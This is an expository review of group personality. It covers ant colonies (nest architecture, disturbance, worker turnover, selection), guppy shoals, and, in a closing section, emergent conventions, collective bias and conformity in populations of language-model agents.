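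Researchers can also study this question indirectly, by comparing colonies that differ in genetic diversity. An experiment with the common black ant found that genetically diverse colonies raised more offspring, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The advantage of genetic diversity* (2021). Romain Libbrecht, who led the study, said his team "assume" this is because these colonies distribute tasks more efficiently. The effect of diversity on behaviour can depend on the kind of ant. *Within-colony genetic diversity differentially affects foraging, nest maintenance, and aggression* compared two kinds of *Messor* harvester ant. In the kind that forages in groups, more diverse colonies were more aggressive, but there was no such relationship in *M. arenarius*, whose workers forage alone.

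### When the workers are nearly identical

If a colony's trait came only from differences between its workers' genes, ages or upbringing, a group of identical workers would have no division of labour. Researchers can test something close to this with a few ant species. The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queen, and its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into near-copies of their mothers. The workers lay at the same time, so researchers can collect a batch of ants of the same age.

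In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li and colleagues made 36 colonies of four or eight ants, all 77 days old and from a single stock colony. They gave each colony a dead worker of another species three times, at one-hour intervals, and counted how often each ant met the body and how often she tried to sting it. One ant met the body 14 times in a trial without trying to sting it, while another tried in 13 of 18 encounters and kept trying for more than ten minutes.

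The ants tended to keep their rank among their nestmates from one trial to the next. In colonies of eight, the correlation between ranks was 0.28 from the first trial to the second and 0.46 from the second to the third. In colonies of four, the correlations were 0.17 (not significant) and 0.41. The team had allowed for how often each ant met the intruder, so they conclude that the ants had different response thresholds. The source of those differences is unclear. Tiny differences in development might be enough, or an ant that stings once might become readier to sting again. The higher correlations in the later trials would fit the second idea, but the ants might also just have been unsettled at first.

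Ants in colonies of eight also differed more from one another than ants in colonies of four. To check whether this was only because a bigger group is more likely to contain an extreme ant, the team repeatedly picked four ants at random from the larger colonies. These samples still varied more than the actual colonies of four. The researchers had assigned the ants to groups at random, so the size of a group seems to affect how different its members become.

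Maruyama, Crosscombe and colleagues (2026) take this idea further in *ϵ-Machine and ϵ-Transducer Analysis of Functional Differentiation in Ant Collectives*. Their "community-first" hypothesis is that the group forms first and creates the differences between its members, so the colony partly produces its workers' personalities as well as being shaped by them. They filmed groups of 50 or 64 workers of another clonal ant, *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, for several hours. Most of the ants huddled together while a few explored. The same few tended to go out repeatedly, though some ants that had been still began exploring partway through.

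The study doesn't establish that the group created these differences. The team used only workers from inside the nest to make the groups as uniform as possible, but they did not match the ants for age. Adding changes in the number of an ant's neighbours to her own recent movements also did not improve predictions of her next movement. Maruyama and colleagues reply that an ant's recent behaviour already reflects earlier encounters, and that an explorer did stop and join the cluster when she ran into other ants. In a simulation where every ant followed the same rule based on her own past behaviour, only temporary clusters formed, unlike the stable ones in the real groups. Something else must hold real clusters together, which could be interaction or longer memory. A better test would be to put the explorers from several groups together and see whether most of them settled into a cluster.

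Clonal ants also provide the clearest case of a colony with its own threshold. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) placed clonal raider ants of the same age on a plate that heated evenly. They kept the plate at 26 °C except for 15 minutes every two hours, when they warmed it. When it got hot enough, the ants became restless for up to a few minutes and then left the nest together in a column.

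At 33 °C, nearly all the ants in a colony usually either stayed or left, and the same colony could do either on different occasions, as expected close to a tipping point. Colonies of 36 workers became more likely than not to evacuate at 34.1 °C, where an evacuation means that at least 90 per cent of the ants were outside at once.

Gal and Kronauer then varied the number of ants from 10 to 200 and found that larger colonies waited for higher temperatures before leaving. This rules out two simple explanations. If each ant made her own estimate of the temperature and the colony averaged them, larger colonies would be more precise but leave at the same temperature. If the most sensitive ant made the whole colony leave, larger colonies would leave at lower temperatures, because they would be more likely to contain a very sensitive ant.

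Mutual excitement, as in colony B, can't explain the result either, because more ants would only add to the alarm. In Gal and Kronauer's mathematical model, ants excite those near them, but the colony as a whole also inhibits each ant from leaving. In a much simplified version, every ant has a threshold of 0.5, and each nestmate still in the nest subtracts 0.001 from the stimulus she feels. A colony of 100 would then leave at about 0.6 and a colony of 200 at about 0.7. Once a few ants left, the restraint on the others would weaken, and the rest would follow.

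The ants in these colonies had the same genes and age, so measuring a typical worker alone could not explain why a colony of 200 stays when a colony of 10 leaves. Colony personality would require colonies of the same size to keep different thresholds, but Gal and Kronauer pooled their results by colony size, so they did not test this.

### When an average is enough

Researchers can predict a colony's behaviour from its average worker when each worker contributes independently and in proportion to her trait. A colony's total crossings of a scented strip nearly meet this condition. Hui and Pinter-Wollman give temperature control in bumblebee nests as another example, and attribute it to the workers' average response threshold. Horna-Lowell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the exploratory behaviour of *Formica fusca* workers predicted how fast their group moved its brood. In such cases,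 researchers need only test a reasonable number of workers from each colony and average their scores.

When workers have thresholds, the average threshold is not enough to predict the colony's response, even if the workers never interact. A researcher could instead test each worker alone with the stimulus the colony will face and add up the reactions. At an alarm of 0.4, this would correctly give 0 attackers for colony A and 50 for colony B, as long as each worker ignored the others. The test would have to be repeated for every strength of stimulus, since at 0.6 colony A would have more attackers than colony B.

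Adding up workers' individual reactions also fails to predict the colony's behavior when one worker's action changes the stimulus for another. Tests of single workers would predict 50 attackers for colony B, but 100 attack. The European bees that never stung in their own colonies but stung alongside Africanized bees are probably a real example. Groups of the desert ant *Veromessor pergandei* are probably another. Horna-Lowell and colleagues reported that groups with both large and small workers dug longer and better connected tunnels than either type's digging would predict.

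Knowing that workers interact is sometimes not enough to predict whether adding more of them will strengthen or weaken a group's response. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues (2025) used a robot to pull, as gently as a single ant would, on food that longhorn crazy ants were carrying home together. Adding ants made the group easier to steer up to an intermediate size, and harder to steer beyond it. To predict this, a researcher would need to know how each ant responds to the pull of the others, and how that response changes with their number.

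Most of these experiments explain how a group behaves at one time, but not why one colony keeps behaving differently from another. Both Argentine ant experiments, for example, tested each group only once. For a difference between colonies to last, something about a colony's composition or the way its workers interact has to last as workers die and others replace them. Horna-Lowell and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had yet to investigate whether colonies have consistent patterns of interaction, and how these would affect colony personality.

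## Does the trait belong to the colony, or to its nest, food and present workers?

The strongest reason to doubt that a colony's personality is its own is that colonies of the harvester ant *Veromessor andrei* change their behaviour when they move to another nest. In *Nest site and weather affect the personality of harvester ant colonies*, Pinter-Wollman, Gordon and Holmes (2012) measured how much the number of active ants changed after they gave a colony food and, on other occasions, after they disturbed it. Colonies that responded more to food also lost fewer active ants after a disturbance, so the differences between colonies held across both situations. But each colony was occupying a particular nest site when the team found this consistency, and they suggested that the nest's structure was partly responsible.

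Researchers would not notice the nest's effect on colony behaviour in an ant that rarely moves, because they would always be testing the colony and its nest together. Pinter-Wollman and Brown (2015) report that *V. andrei* colonies move often. A colony may dig a new nest, return to an old one, or take over one dug by another colony. Moving takes it further from its nearest neighbours, which reduces fights between their foragers.

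### How a nest changes a colony's behaviour

Pinter-Wollman (2015), in *Nest architecture shapes the collective behaviour of harvester ants*, followed 28 *V. andrei* colonies near San Diego for two months, during which some of them moved as many as eight times. About once a week, she put a small cube of apple near each nest entrance and counted the ants on it every minute for 20 minutes. The number of ants rose quickly and then levelled off, so she fitted the curve

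N(t) = N_max × t / (T₅₀ + t)

where N(t) is the number of ants after t minutes, N_max is the level the curve approaches, and T₅₀ is the time it takes to reach half that level. If N_max is 40 and T₅₀ is five minutes, there are 20 ants on the apple after five minutes and about 27 after ten. She used 1/T₅₀ as the colony's recruitment speed, which measures how fast the ants gather regardless of how many eventually come.

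When a colony moved out, she poured plaster into the empty nest and drew the cast as a network, with chambers as points and tunnels as lines. She had both a cast and recruitment data for 32 nests, which 17 colonies had occupied. Colonies recruited faster when more tunnels led into the chamber by the entrance, chambers throughout the nest had more connections, and the tunnels formed more loops. Chamber volume made no clear difference.

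Harvester ants regulate their foraging in the entrance chamber, where workers touch antennae. If more tunnels lead into that chamber, ants from more parts of the nest can reach it and learn about the food. Loops provide another route when a tunnel is blocked. UC San Diego gave this explanation when it announced the study, but Pinter-Wollman counted ants on the apple and did not measure encounters underground.

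The evidence that nest architecture matters is suggestive but not strong. Three of the five features tested were related to recruitment speed, with P values between 0.03 and 0.05. These three overlap, because a nest with more tunnels per chamber will usually have more loops. There were also fewer than two nests per colony on average, so the result depends heavily on comparisons between different colonies. Moving to a new nest also changes a colony's neighbours and the food within its reach, and either could affect how it forages.

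Exchanging nests would be a better test, and *V. andrei* would suit it because colonies readily use one another's nests. Suppose colony A takes four minutes to gather half its recruits and colony B eight. If A then takes eight minutes in B's nest and B takes four in A's, the difference came from the nests. If their times stay the same, it came from the colonies.

### When the colony builds the nest

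A nest is hard to class as external to the colony because the colony helps make it. Biologists call a structure that an animal builds, such as a spider's web, an extended phenotype, meaning a trait expressed outside the animal's body. If colonies differ in how they dig, a colony could be indirectly affecting its own foraging through the nest it dug.

In *Harvester ant nest architecture is more strongly affected by intrinsic than extrinsic factors*, O'Fallon, Horna Lowell and colleagues (2022) took workers from four colonies of *V. andrei* and four of another harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex californicus*. They divided workers from each colony into four groups of 50, one for each combination of hot or cold and humid or dry air. Each group dug a nest in a bucket of identical moist sand for a week, and the researchers then filled the nests with wax to make casts.

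Groups from different colonies dug tunnels of different widths, and their nests differed in overall size (P = 0.031) and in whether they contained loops (P = 0.011). More of the nests dug in the heat had loops, but temperature had no other clear effect, and humidity had none. The result for tunnel width looks much stronger (P < 0.0001), but the analysis counted each stretch of tunnel separately, and there were only 32 nests and eight colonies. The colony differences might also come from workers' body size or the colony's age, neither of which the team measured. Still, the groups were equal in number and dug in the same sand, so they must have brought some difference with them from their colonies.

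Whether a nest is external to the colony therefore depends on how the colony got it. Pinter-Wollman cites work on a Florida harvester ant whose colonies dig a similar nest each time they move, and suggests that such colonies may keep their way of foraging. A *V. andrei* colony that takes over a neighbour's nest is living in a nest that another colony dug. A colony that chooses among several empty nests is an intermediate case, though she found no sign that colonies stayed longer in nests where they recruited faster (a correlation of 0.03).

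Across species, nest structure and foraging also influence each other. *Foraging behaviour affects nest architecture in a cross-species comparison of ant nests*, by O'Fallon, Drager and colleagues, links the structure of ants' nests to how each species forages. Researchers can still treat the nest as fixed during a single foraging test, because a colony digs or chooses a nest much more slowly than it responds to a piece of apple.

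### Food, parasites, age and disturbance

Other influences can make colonies differ for days, months or years. Horna-Lowell and colleagues cite an experiment in which Argentine ant colonies without sugar were consistently less active and aggressive than well-fed ones. This difference might last only as long as the shortage. They also cite a study in which Argentine ants were less aggressive when they had aphids, which supply ants with sugary honeydew, so the effect of food is not simple.

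The acorn ant *Temnothorax longispinosus* becomes more aggressive after it meets a parasitic ant that raids its nests for brood. Bengston and Jandt report in *The development of collective personality* that the extra aggression disappeared within 14 days. A researcher who tested colonies twice in one week could easily mistake this temporary aggression for personality. It would not explain Modlmeier's results with the same species, because he waited four to five months between rounds of testing.

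An age gap can make two colonies behave differently for longer than almost any study lasts. Red harvester ant colonies can live for 20 to 30 years and become less aggressive as they grow, so a young colony might be more aggressive than an old neighbour in every test for several summers. Age is a property of the colony, but the difference in aggression would disappear if one compared the two colonies at the same stage. In the rock ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, however, aggression is unrelated to colony size.

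The clearest evidence on how long an outside influence lasts comes from leafcutter ants, which grow a fungus for food. In *The effects of disturbance threat on leaf-cutting ant colonies* (2016), Norman, Pamminger and Hughes uncovered the fungus gardens of six young colonies for two minutes at a time, four or five days a week for 17 months. In nature, only something like an armadillo attack would expose a garden this way. They left the gardens of seven other colonies covered.

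At the end of the experiment, workers from the disturbed colonies opened their mandibles at threats more readily. When the researchers touched them with a toothpick, they responded aggressively no more often, but their aggressive responses were more intense. The disturbed colonies had not produced more soldiers or larger workers.

Norman's team then split each of the seven undisturbed colonies in half and disturbed one half for two weeks. Workers from the disturbed halves became more aggressive and responded more to threats. Two weeks after the disturbance stopped, the halves differed only in how long ants spent on the light side of a dish. That difference had reversed, with ants from the disturbed halves now spending less time there. Because both halves came from the same colony, differences between colonies cannot explain these results.

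A difference between colonies can therefore outlast the workers and still have an external cause. The disturbance continued for 17 months, long enough for about four generations of adult leafcutter workers, and each generation experienced it. Someone who compared the colonies at the end would have found a difference that had apparently survived several complete changes of workforce. The team tested recovery only after the two-week disturbance, so the effects of the 17-month disturbance might fade more slowly.

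### What lasts when the workers are replaced

Red harvester ants, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, are well suited to testing whether a colony's trait outlasts its workers. A worker lives for about a year, but the colony's one queen produces workers for decades. Deborah Gordon's group has taken a census of about 300 colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico, every year since 1988, so they can return to the same colony after all its workers have been replaced.

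Harvester ants lose water while they search for food in the sun, and they get water only from the fats in the seeds they eat. On dry days, some colonies send out fewer foragers, which saves water but brings in less food. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, asked whether the same colonies did this year after year. They counted foragers for 30 seconds at each nest, on seven to eleven mornings each August, in five of the years from 2016 to 2021.

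The team counted a colony as consistently cutting back if, in most of the years they observed it, it foraged at least 20 per cent less on the driest days than on the most humid ones. Of 93 colonies with at least two years of data, 35 met this standard, 22 rarely or never cut back, and the rest did so in some years. The humidity at which colonies cut back differed between years. Foraging was high at 70 per cent humidity in 2016, a dry year, but many colonies cut back at the same humidity in 2018, when most days were more humid.

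Some colonies would look consistent by luck alone. Under the team's second measure, a colony passed in a given year if it cut back more than the median colony. A colony with no lasting tendency would have about an even chance of passing each year. Its chance of passing would be 1/4 for both of two years, 1/2 for at least two of three, and 5/16 for at least three of four. The team observed 42 colonies in two years, 33 in three, 17 in four and one in all five, so about 33 colonies would pass in most of their observed years by chance, compared with the 27 that did.

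The number of colonies that should meet the 20 per cent standard by luck is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many met it each year. If about half did, the expected number would again be 33, close to the 35 the team found. Gordon and colleagues also showed that the colonies they classed as consistent cut back more than others, but they used the same counts to classify the colonies and to compare them, which almost guaranteed a difference. They could avoid this by classifying colonies on their early years and comparing them in later ones.

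Physiology provides better evidence that the colonies really differ. Workers from colonies that cut back on foraging tolerate water stress less well than workers from other colonies. The two kinds of colony also differ in the activity of genes related to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and ants forage more when researchers feed them dopamine. These physiological differences are unlikely to match the differences in foraging by chance.

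Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, followed 17 colonies for three years and found that differences in their foraging activity persisted from year to year. Few workers would have lived through the whole study. Together, these results make it fairly likely that some differences between colonies in foraging outlast the workers, although the evidence is weaker for restraint on dry days than for foraging in general.

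The queen is the most obvious source of continuity, since each year's workers are her offspring. Bengston and Jandt cite a bumblebee study in which more cautious queens tended to produce more cautious workers. They also predict that if a beekeeper replaced the queen of a honeybee colony bred to collect nectar with one from a line bred to collect pollen, the colony's foraging would change gradually as the new queen's daughters took the place of the old queen's. If the foraging stayed the same, the nest or the way older bees rear younger ones would be a more likely source of continuity.

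A harvester ant colony's nest can also outlast its workers. Gordon and colleagues found that the colonies that cut back on foraging were spread across the study site, so location does not seem to explain their behaviour. Differences between the nests themselves could still contribute.

### Inheritance and selection

Natural selection can act on restraint in foraging if restraint affects how many offspring colonies a colony produces and if those offspring inherit it. In 2013 Gordon reported that colonies that foraged less in dry conditions had more offspring colonies than those that did not. The number of offspring colonies is a far better measure of success than the food that bold ant colonies won in laboratory contests.

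The link between staying in on dry days and raising more new queens is still a correlation. A large store of seeds could allow a colony to do both. To show that restraint itself helps, researchers would have to change how much colonies forage and follow them for years, which would be difficult in a species whose colonies take about five years to mature.

Inheritance is the weaker part of the argument. Ten years after the 2013 study, Gordon and colleagues still wrote that selection could shape this behaviour "if" it is heritable. Reasons to expect that it is include the physiological differences between colonies and, in honeybees, the association between a colony's allele frequencies and its aggression. But the most direct evidence would be offspring colonies resembling their parent colonies even when they live in different conditions.

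Restraint may also no longer be an advantage. The 2013 result covers the early part of a drought that began around 2000 and has since become the region's worst in 1,200 years. Gordon and colleagues point out that as seeds become scarcer, colonies that stay in may fail to store enough food, especially if their neighbours keep foraging. Selection would still act on colonies, but it would favour different ones at different times, which could help to explain why colonies still differ.

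The harvester ant work is therefore good evidence that how a colony forages is linked to its reproductive success. This link makes selection on a colony trait plausible, but it doesn't show that such selection has changed how these ants behave.

### A useful summary or a property of the colony

Some researchers treat a colony trait as a statistical summary that predicts the colony's behaviour. On this view, a colony is aggressive if its past scores predict that it will be more aggressive than other colonies next time. This is all a beekeeper needs to know to decide which hive to approach carefully. The prediction can be accurate whether the aggression is caused by the queen, the workers or a neighbouring colony that keeps robbing the hive's honey.

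Its weakness is that it can fail without warning when the cause changes. Scores from the disturbed leafcutters would have predicted their behaviour well during the disturbance and poorly two weeks later. The same statistics can also be a reason to attribute the trait to something other than the colony. If recruitment speed in *V. andrei* depended mostly on the nest, a score for each nest would predict the ants' behaviour better than a score for each colony, and on this view it would make more sense to call the nest fast than the colony.

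Others argue that the trait belongs to the colony because the colony is a superorganism. Horna-Lowell and colleagues say that selection acts on colonies in most ants because the workers are sterile, and Gordon and colleagues treat a colony's flexibility as an individual's because the colony reproduces as an individual. If selection has favoured colonies that stay in on dry days, then restraint serves the colony's own reproduction, much as resting in the shade serves a desert mammal's.

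This argument gives a good reason to study colonies as units, but it shows less about particular traits. *V. andrei* colonies are superorganisms whether or not their responsiveness depends on the nest. Selection could also act on a colony trait that is only the sum of what the workers do. Gordon's group found that the foragers of one red harvester ant colony share a threshold for when it is too dry to go out. If so, we might learn nearly everything about the colony's restraint by measuring a few foragers, even though selection acts on the colony.

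### Fish shoals

If only superorganisms could have group traits, groups of fish should not have them. Guppies reproduce individually rather than as a shoal, and shoals can gain and lose members without founding new shoals.

In *Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making*, Clark, Waples and colleagues (2025) caught female guppies haphazardly from one tank and assigned them at random to shoals of four. Starting the next day, they tested each shoal in a five-armed maze once a day for four days, and they obtained usable tracks from 18 shoals. The fish heard only a recording of their home tank on two of the days, and the researchers added loud white noise on the other two.

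The shoals differed consistently in all five of the behaviours for which the team could calculate repeatability.

| Behaviour of the shoal | Repeatability (R) |
|---|---|
| Average swimming speed | 0.68 |
| Moves into an empty arm | 0.71 |
| How closely the fish kept together | 0.71 |
| Total moves into arms | 0.74 |
| Moves into an arm where another fish already was | 0.78 |

These values are higher than most for ant colonies, though the tests were on consecutive days, which tends to raise R. The estimates are also uncertain. The interval for speed, for example, is 0.46 to 0.82.

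Because each shoal kept the same four fish throughout, its consistency could come from the fish themselves. Suppose that each guppy swims at her own lasting speed, plus a deviation that varies from day to day, and ignores the others. When one averages four such fish, the variance of the lasting part falls to a quarter of its value for single fish, and so does the variance of the daily deviations:

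R of the shoal = (V_between/4) / (V_between/4 + V_within/4) = R of a single fish

If guppies with an R of 0.4 ignored one another, their shoals would therefore also have an R of 0.4 for average speed. Biro and Stamps put the average R for animals at or below 0.4, so the shoals seem more consistent than groups of four ordinary fish that ignored one another would be. The guppies may have amplified small differences by speeding one another up or slowing one another down. But each fish may also have been unusually consistent, and each shoal lived in its own net between trials, so conditions in the nets could have contributed too.

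Clark's team could not tell whether the differences between shoals came from the members or from the interactions between them, because they did not track individual fish from one day to the next. Testing each fish alone and then moving the fish between shoals would help. If shoals with similar members consistently behaved differently from each other, there would be more reason to attribute the trait to the shoal.

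The guppy shoals still meet the definition of group personality, so a group can have one without being a unit of selection. A defender of the superorganism view could reply that the shoals differ because of which fish happened to be caught together, while a colony's restraint may have evolved because it helps the colony reproduce. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns why a trait exists. Whether the trait belongs to the group or only to its members has to be tested in the same way for shoals and colonies.

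### Three criteria for a group's own trait

There is good reason to attribute a trait to the group itself if it persists when members are replaced and when the setting changes, and if it predicts the group's behaviour better than the members' separate traits do. A consistent difference that meets none of these criteria is still personality by the usual definition, but it could come from the current members or the place where they live.

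To see whether a trait persists through turnover, researchers need to retest the group after most of its members have changed. A colony can pass this test because its queen keeps producing similar workers, but the trait still belongs to the colony because the queen is part of it. Turnover is not enough if the surroundings stay the same, as the leafcutters' 17 months of disturbance showed.

If a trait belongs to the group rather than its setting, differences between groups should remain when the groups move to another nest or eat different food. Their behaviour may change as long as their ranking stays the same, as it does among *V. andrei* colonies in dry weather. The new conditions must be ones the animals could ordinarily meet, because almost any trait would disappear in harsh enough conditions. If a group builds its own nest, researchers can test it both there and in a nest that another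 group built.

Researchers can test the members separately, use their scores to predict what the group will do, and check whether adding the group's own past behaviour improves the prediction. The clonal raider ants that evacuated a heated nest are a good example of group behaviour that goes beyond the members' traits. This criterion is the hardest to apply because an ant or fish may behave strangely when it is alone, so a poor prediction could reflect a bad test of the members rather than a trait of the group.

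| Trait | Persists through turnover? | Survives a change of setting? | Predicts more than members' traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness in *Veromessor andrei* | Not tested | Apparently not, when the colony changes nest | Not tested |
| Restraint on dry days in red harvester ants | Possibly | Not tested | Perhaps not, since foragers share a threshold |
| Raised aggression in disturbed leafcutters | Probably, while the disturbance continues | No, it disappeared within two weeks | Not tested |
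| Aggression in acorn ants | Yes, after more than half the workers had changed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wall building in *Temnothorax rugatulus* | Not tested | Yes, in fresh nests with damper or drier air | Not tested |
| Movement in guppy shoals | Not tested | Yes, with and without added noise | Possibly |

None of these traits is known to meet all three criteria, mainly because nobody has applied all three to the same groups. Wall building would be a good trait to start with, because the colonies fit in a small box and rebuild whenever someone moves them. Researchers could retest the colonies after a year, swap half-built walls between them, and measure how many stones each worker carries when she builds alone.

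## What group-level traits have been found in populations of AI agents?

Populations of AI agents settle on shared conventions, develop preferences that their members don't show when tested alone, and sometimes keep an opinion they would not have chosen if they had started evenly split. Researchers have found these patterns in many separate populations, but they have rarely retested the same populations to see whether the differences between them last, which is the basic test of personality in ant colonies.

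Most of these experiments use many copies of one language model. For each copy, a program writes a prompt that gives the rules of a game or task and usually describes what other agents have done. The model answers, the program passes the answer on, and the process repeats. An agent's only memory is what the program writes into its prompt, so researchers can lengthen that memory or remove it. At the end, they measure something about the whole group, such as how many agents agree. One group followed from start to finish is called a run, and the number of runs is the sample size, just as the number of colonies is in ant studies.

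### Shared conventions and collective bias

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention the larger group. Agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

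The groups still agreed on a letter. The team tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 20 to 40 populations per model. For every model except the oldest, Llama 2, populations shared a letter after about 15 rounds, where one round has as many pairings as there are agents. Populations of the same model could settle on different letters, and they generally kept them. Each agent remembers only five interactions, so a convention soon continues without any agent remembering how it began.

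Some letters won more often than others. This is unsurprising for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose agents already preferred certain letters on their first choice. Claude and Llama 2 agents had no significant preference at first, yet their populations still favoured particular letters. When the team offered only Q and M, agents of all four models started out close to neutral, but their populations again leaned towards one letter. The team calls this collective bias.

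They traced its origin in Llama 3.1, whose agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn. An agent that matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that didn't almost always switched, so the second choices were balanced too. On the third turn, M's share rose to 56 per cent. Agents that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Agents then met M more often, matched on it more often, and repeated it.

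Single agents therefore show no sign of the collective bias only when they are tested with an empty memory. The team found the asymmetry by testing agents alone with the right history in memory. Interaction supplies those histories and amplifies a small difference, much as alarm pheromone can amplify small differences in a bee colony.

The team also tested how firmly a population holds its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

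### The effect of group size

Running thousands of live agents is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced them with simulated agents. With two words to choose from, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The team measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, and the simulated agents followed those probabilities. The results closely matched those from live agents, so in this game one can predict what a population will do from how a single agent responds to every possible history.

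Researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a Qwen model on 11 pairs of words, and simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. For example, agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

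Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent as the populations grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out, so the slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories decides it.

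If all large populations of one model choose the same word, they don't differ from one another, so their repeatability would be zero even if each one was steady over time. The bias would distinguish GPT-4o populations from Llama populations, which is more like a difference between ant species than between colonies. Lasting differences between populations of the same model are more likely in smaller groups, where chance can lead them to different choices.

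### Groups that get stuck

Populations can also differ because of their past. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. The agents had no memory, and at each step the researchers showed one agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which side it supported.

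Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The team found that, for almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chooses A follows the formula

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own bias towards A. In an invented example, β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent in an evenly split group then chooses A 69 per cent of the time. But if 45 of 50 agents support B, it chooses A only 8 per cent of the time. This is less than the 10 per cent who already support A, so the group moves further towards B and settles with about 94 per cent supporting it. If h were 0.3, an agent facing the same split would choose A 12 per cent of the time, and the group would drift back to A.

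When groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents considered whether to go by gender self-identification or biological sex, the outcome depended on how opinion was split at the start. The team ran 25 groups of 50 agents from each of seven starting splits. Groups that began evenly split moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents began in favour of biological sex, some groups moved towards self-identification and others towards biological sex. When 45 did, virtually all the groups stayed in favour of biological sex. But on renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended up supporting renewables whatever the starting split.

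According to the formula, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap a Gemma group in this way, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 opinion pairs per model, starting each group with 95 per cent of agents on the side they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered.

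The researchers then added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a Gemma group of 50 and later removed them. The group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back, whereas the leafcutter ants tended to recover after their two weeks of disturbance. Two groups of identical agents can therefore hold opposite opinions because of agents that are no longer present.

The team calls these groups "misaligned", a word AI researchers normally use for systems that act against human values or their developers' intentions. Here it means only that a group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. The finding would be just as interesting if the model initially preferred the harmful option.

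### When single agents predict a network

In these experiments every agent could meet or observe every other, but on a social network agents follow different numbers of accounts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether measurements of single agents still predict the group's behavior in such networks. They used a small open model, mistral:7b, in networks of 1,000 agents. Some agents began by sharing a political post, and the others decided whether to pass it on after learning how many of the accounts they followed had done so. The researchers used four posts and three types of network, and for nearly every combination they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 sizes of the starting group.

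They first measured the chance that a single agent would share a post when m of its k contacts had shared it, f(m, k). This took about two million queries per post. An agent gets another chance to share whenever one more contact does, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent's chances of sharing a post at its first three opportunities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that it had shared by the third would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities in an existing theory of cascades to predict how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly more easily than predicted.

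The prediction failed when it used only the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared and ignored the number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with 20 sharers among 100 shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, predictions that used one average response for every agent missed the final percentage of agents that shared by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. The error disappeared when every agent had the same number of contacts.

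The network therefore determines whom each agent hears from and also changes how readily the agent responds. One can still predict the group's behavior by testing its members in the situations they will meet. As the researchers acknowledge, this was almost guaranteed to work in their experiment because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Agents that remember, differ from one another or read each other's arguments would need to be tested in far more situations. The study also used only one model and one prompt.

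### Mixing personalities

Researchers can also vary a group's composition directly, as Hui and Pinter-Wollman did with exploratory ants. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulated societies, nearly all with 100 agents, on a purpose-built social media platform. Each agent's prompt described its openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the "Big Five" traits of human personality. Some societies had a higher or lower average for one trait, and others had the same averages but more or less variation among agents. Every five rounds, each agent privately rated its opinions on topics such as gun control from −3 to 3.

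Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B, usually with eight societies for each composition. Bin Tareaf used five other models as checks but excluded two because the personality prompts did not change their questionnaire answers reliably or strongly enough.

Variety of personality had the largest effects. In the main model, the variance of opinion was about 1.3 in an ordinary society and nearly 0.8 lower in one whose agents had almost identical personalities. Agents in these uniform societies also argued less with political opponents. Very agreeable societies converged too, but on a more extreme position. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to an agent on the opposite side, compared with 72 of 435 in ordinary societies.

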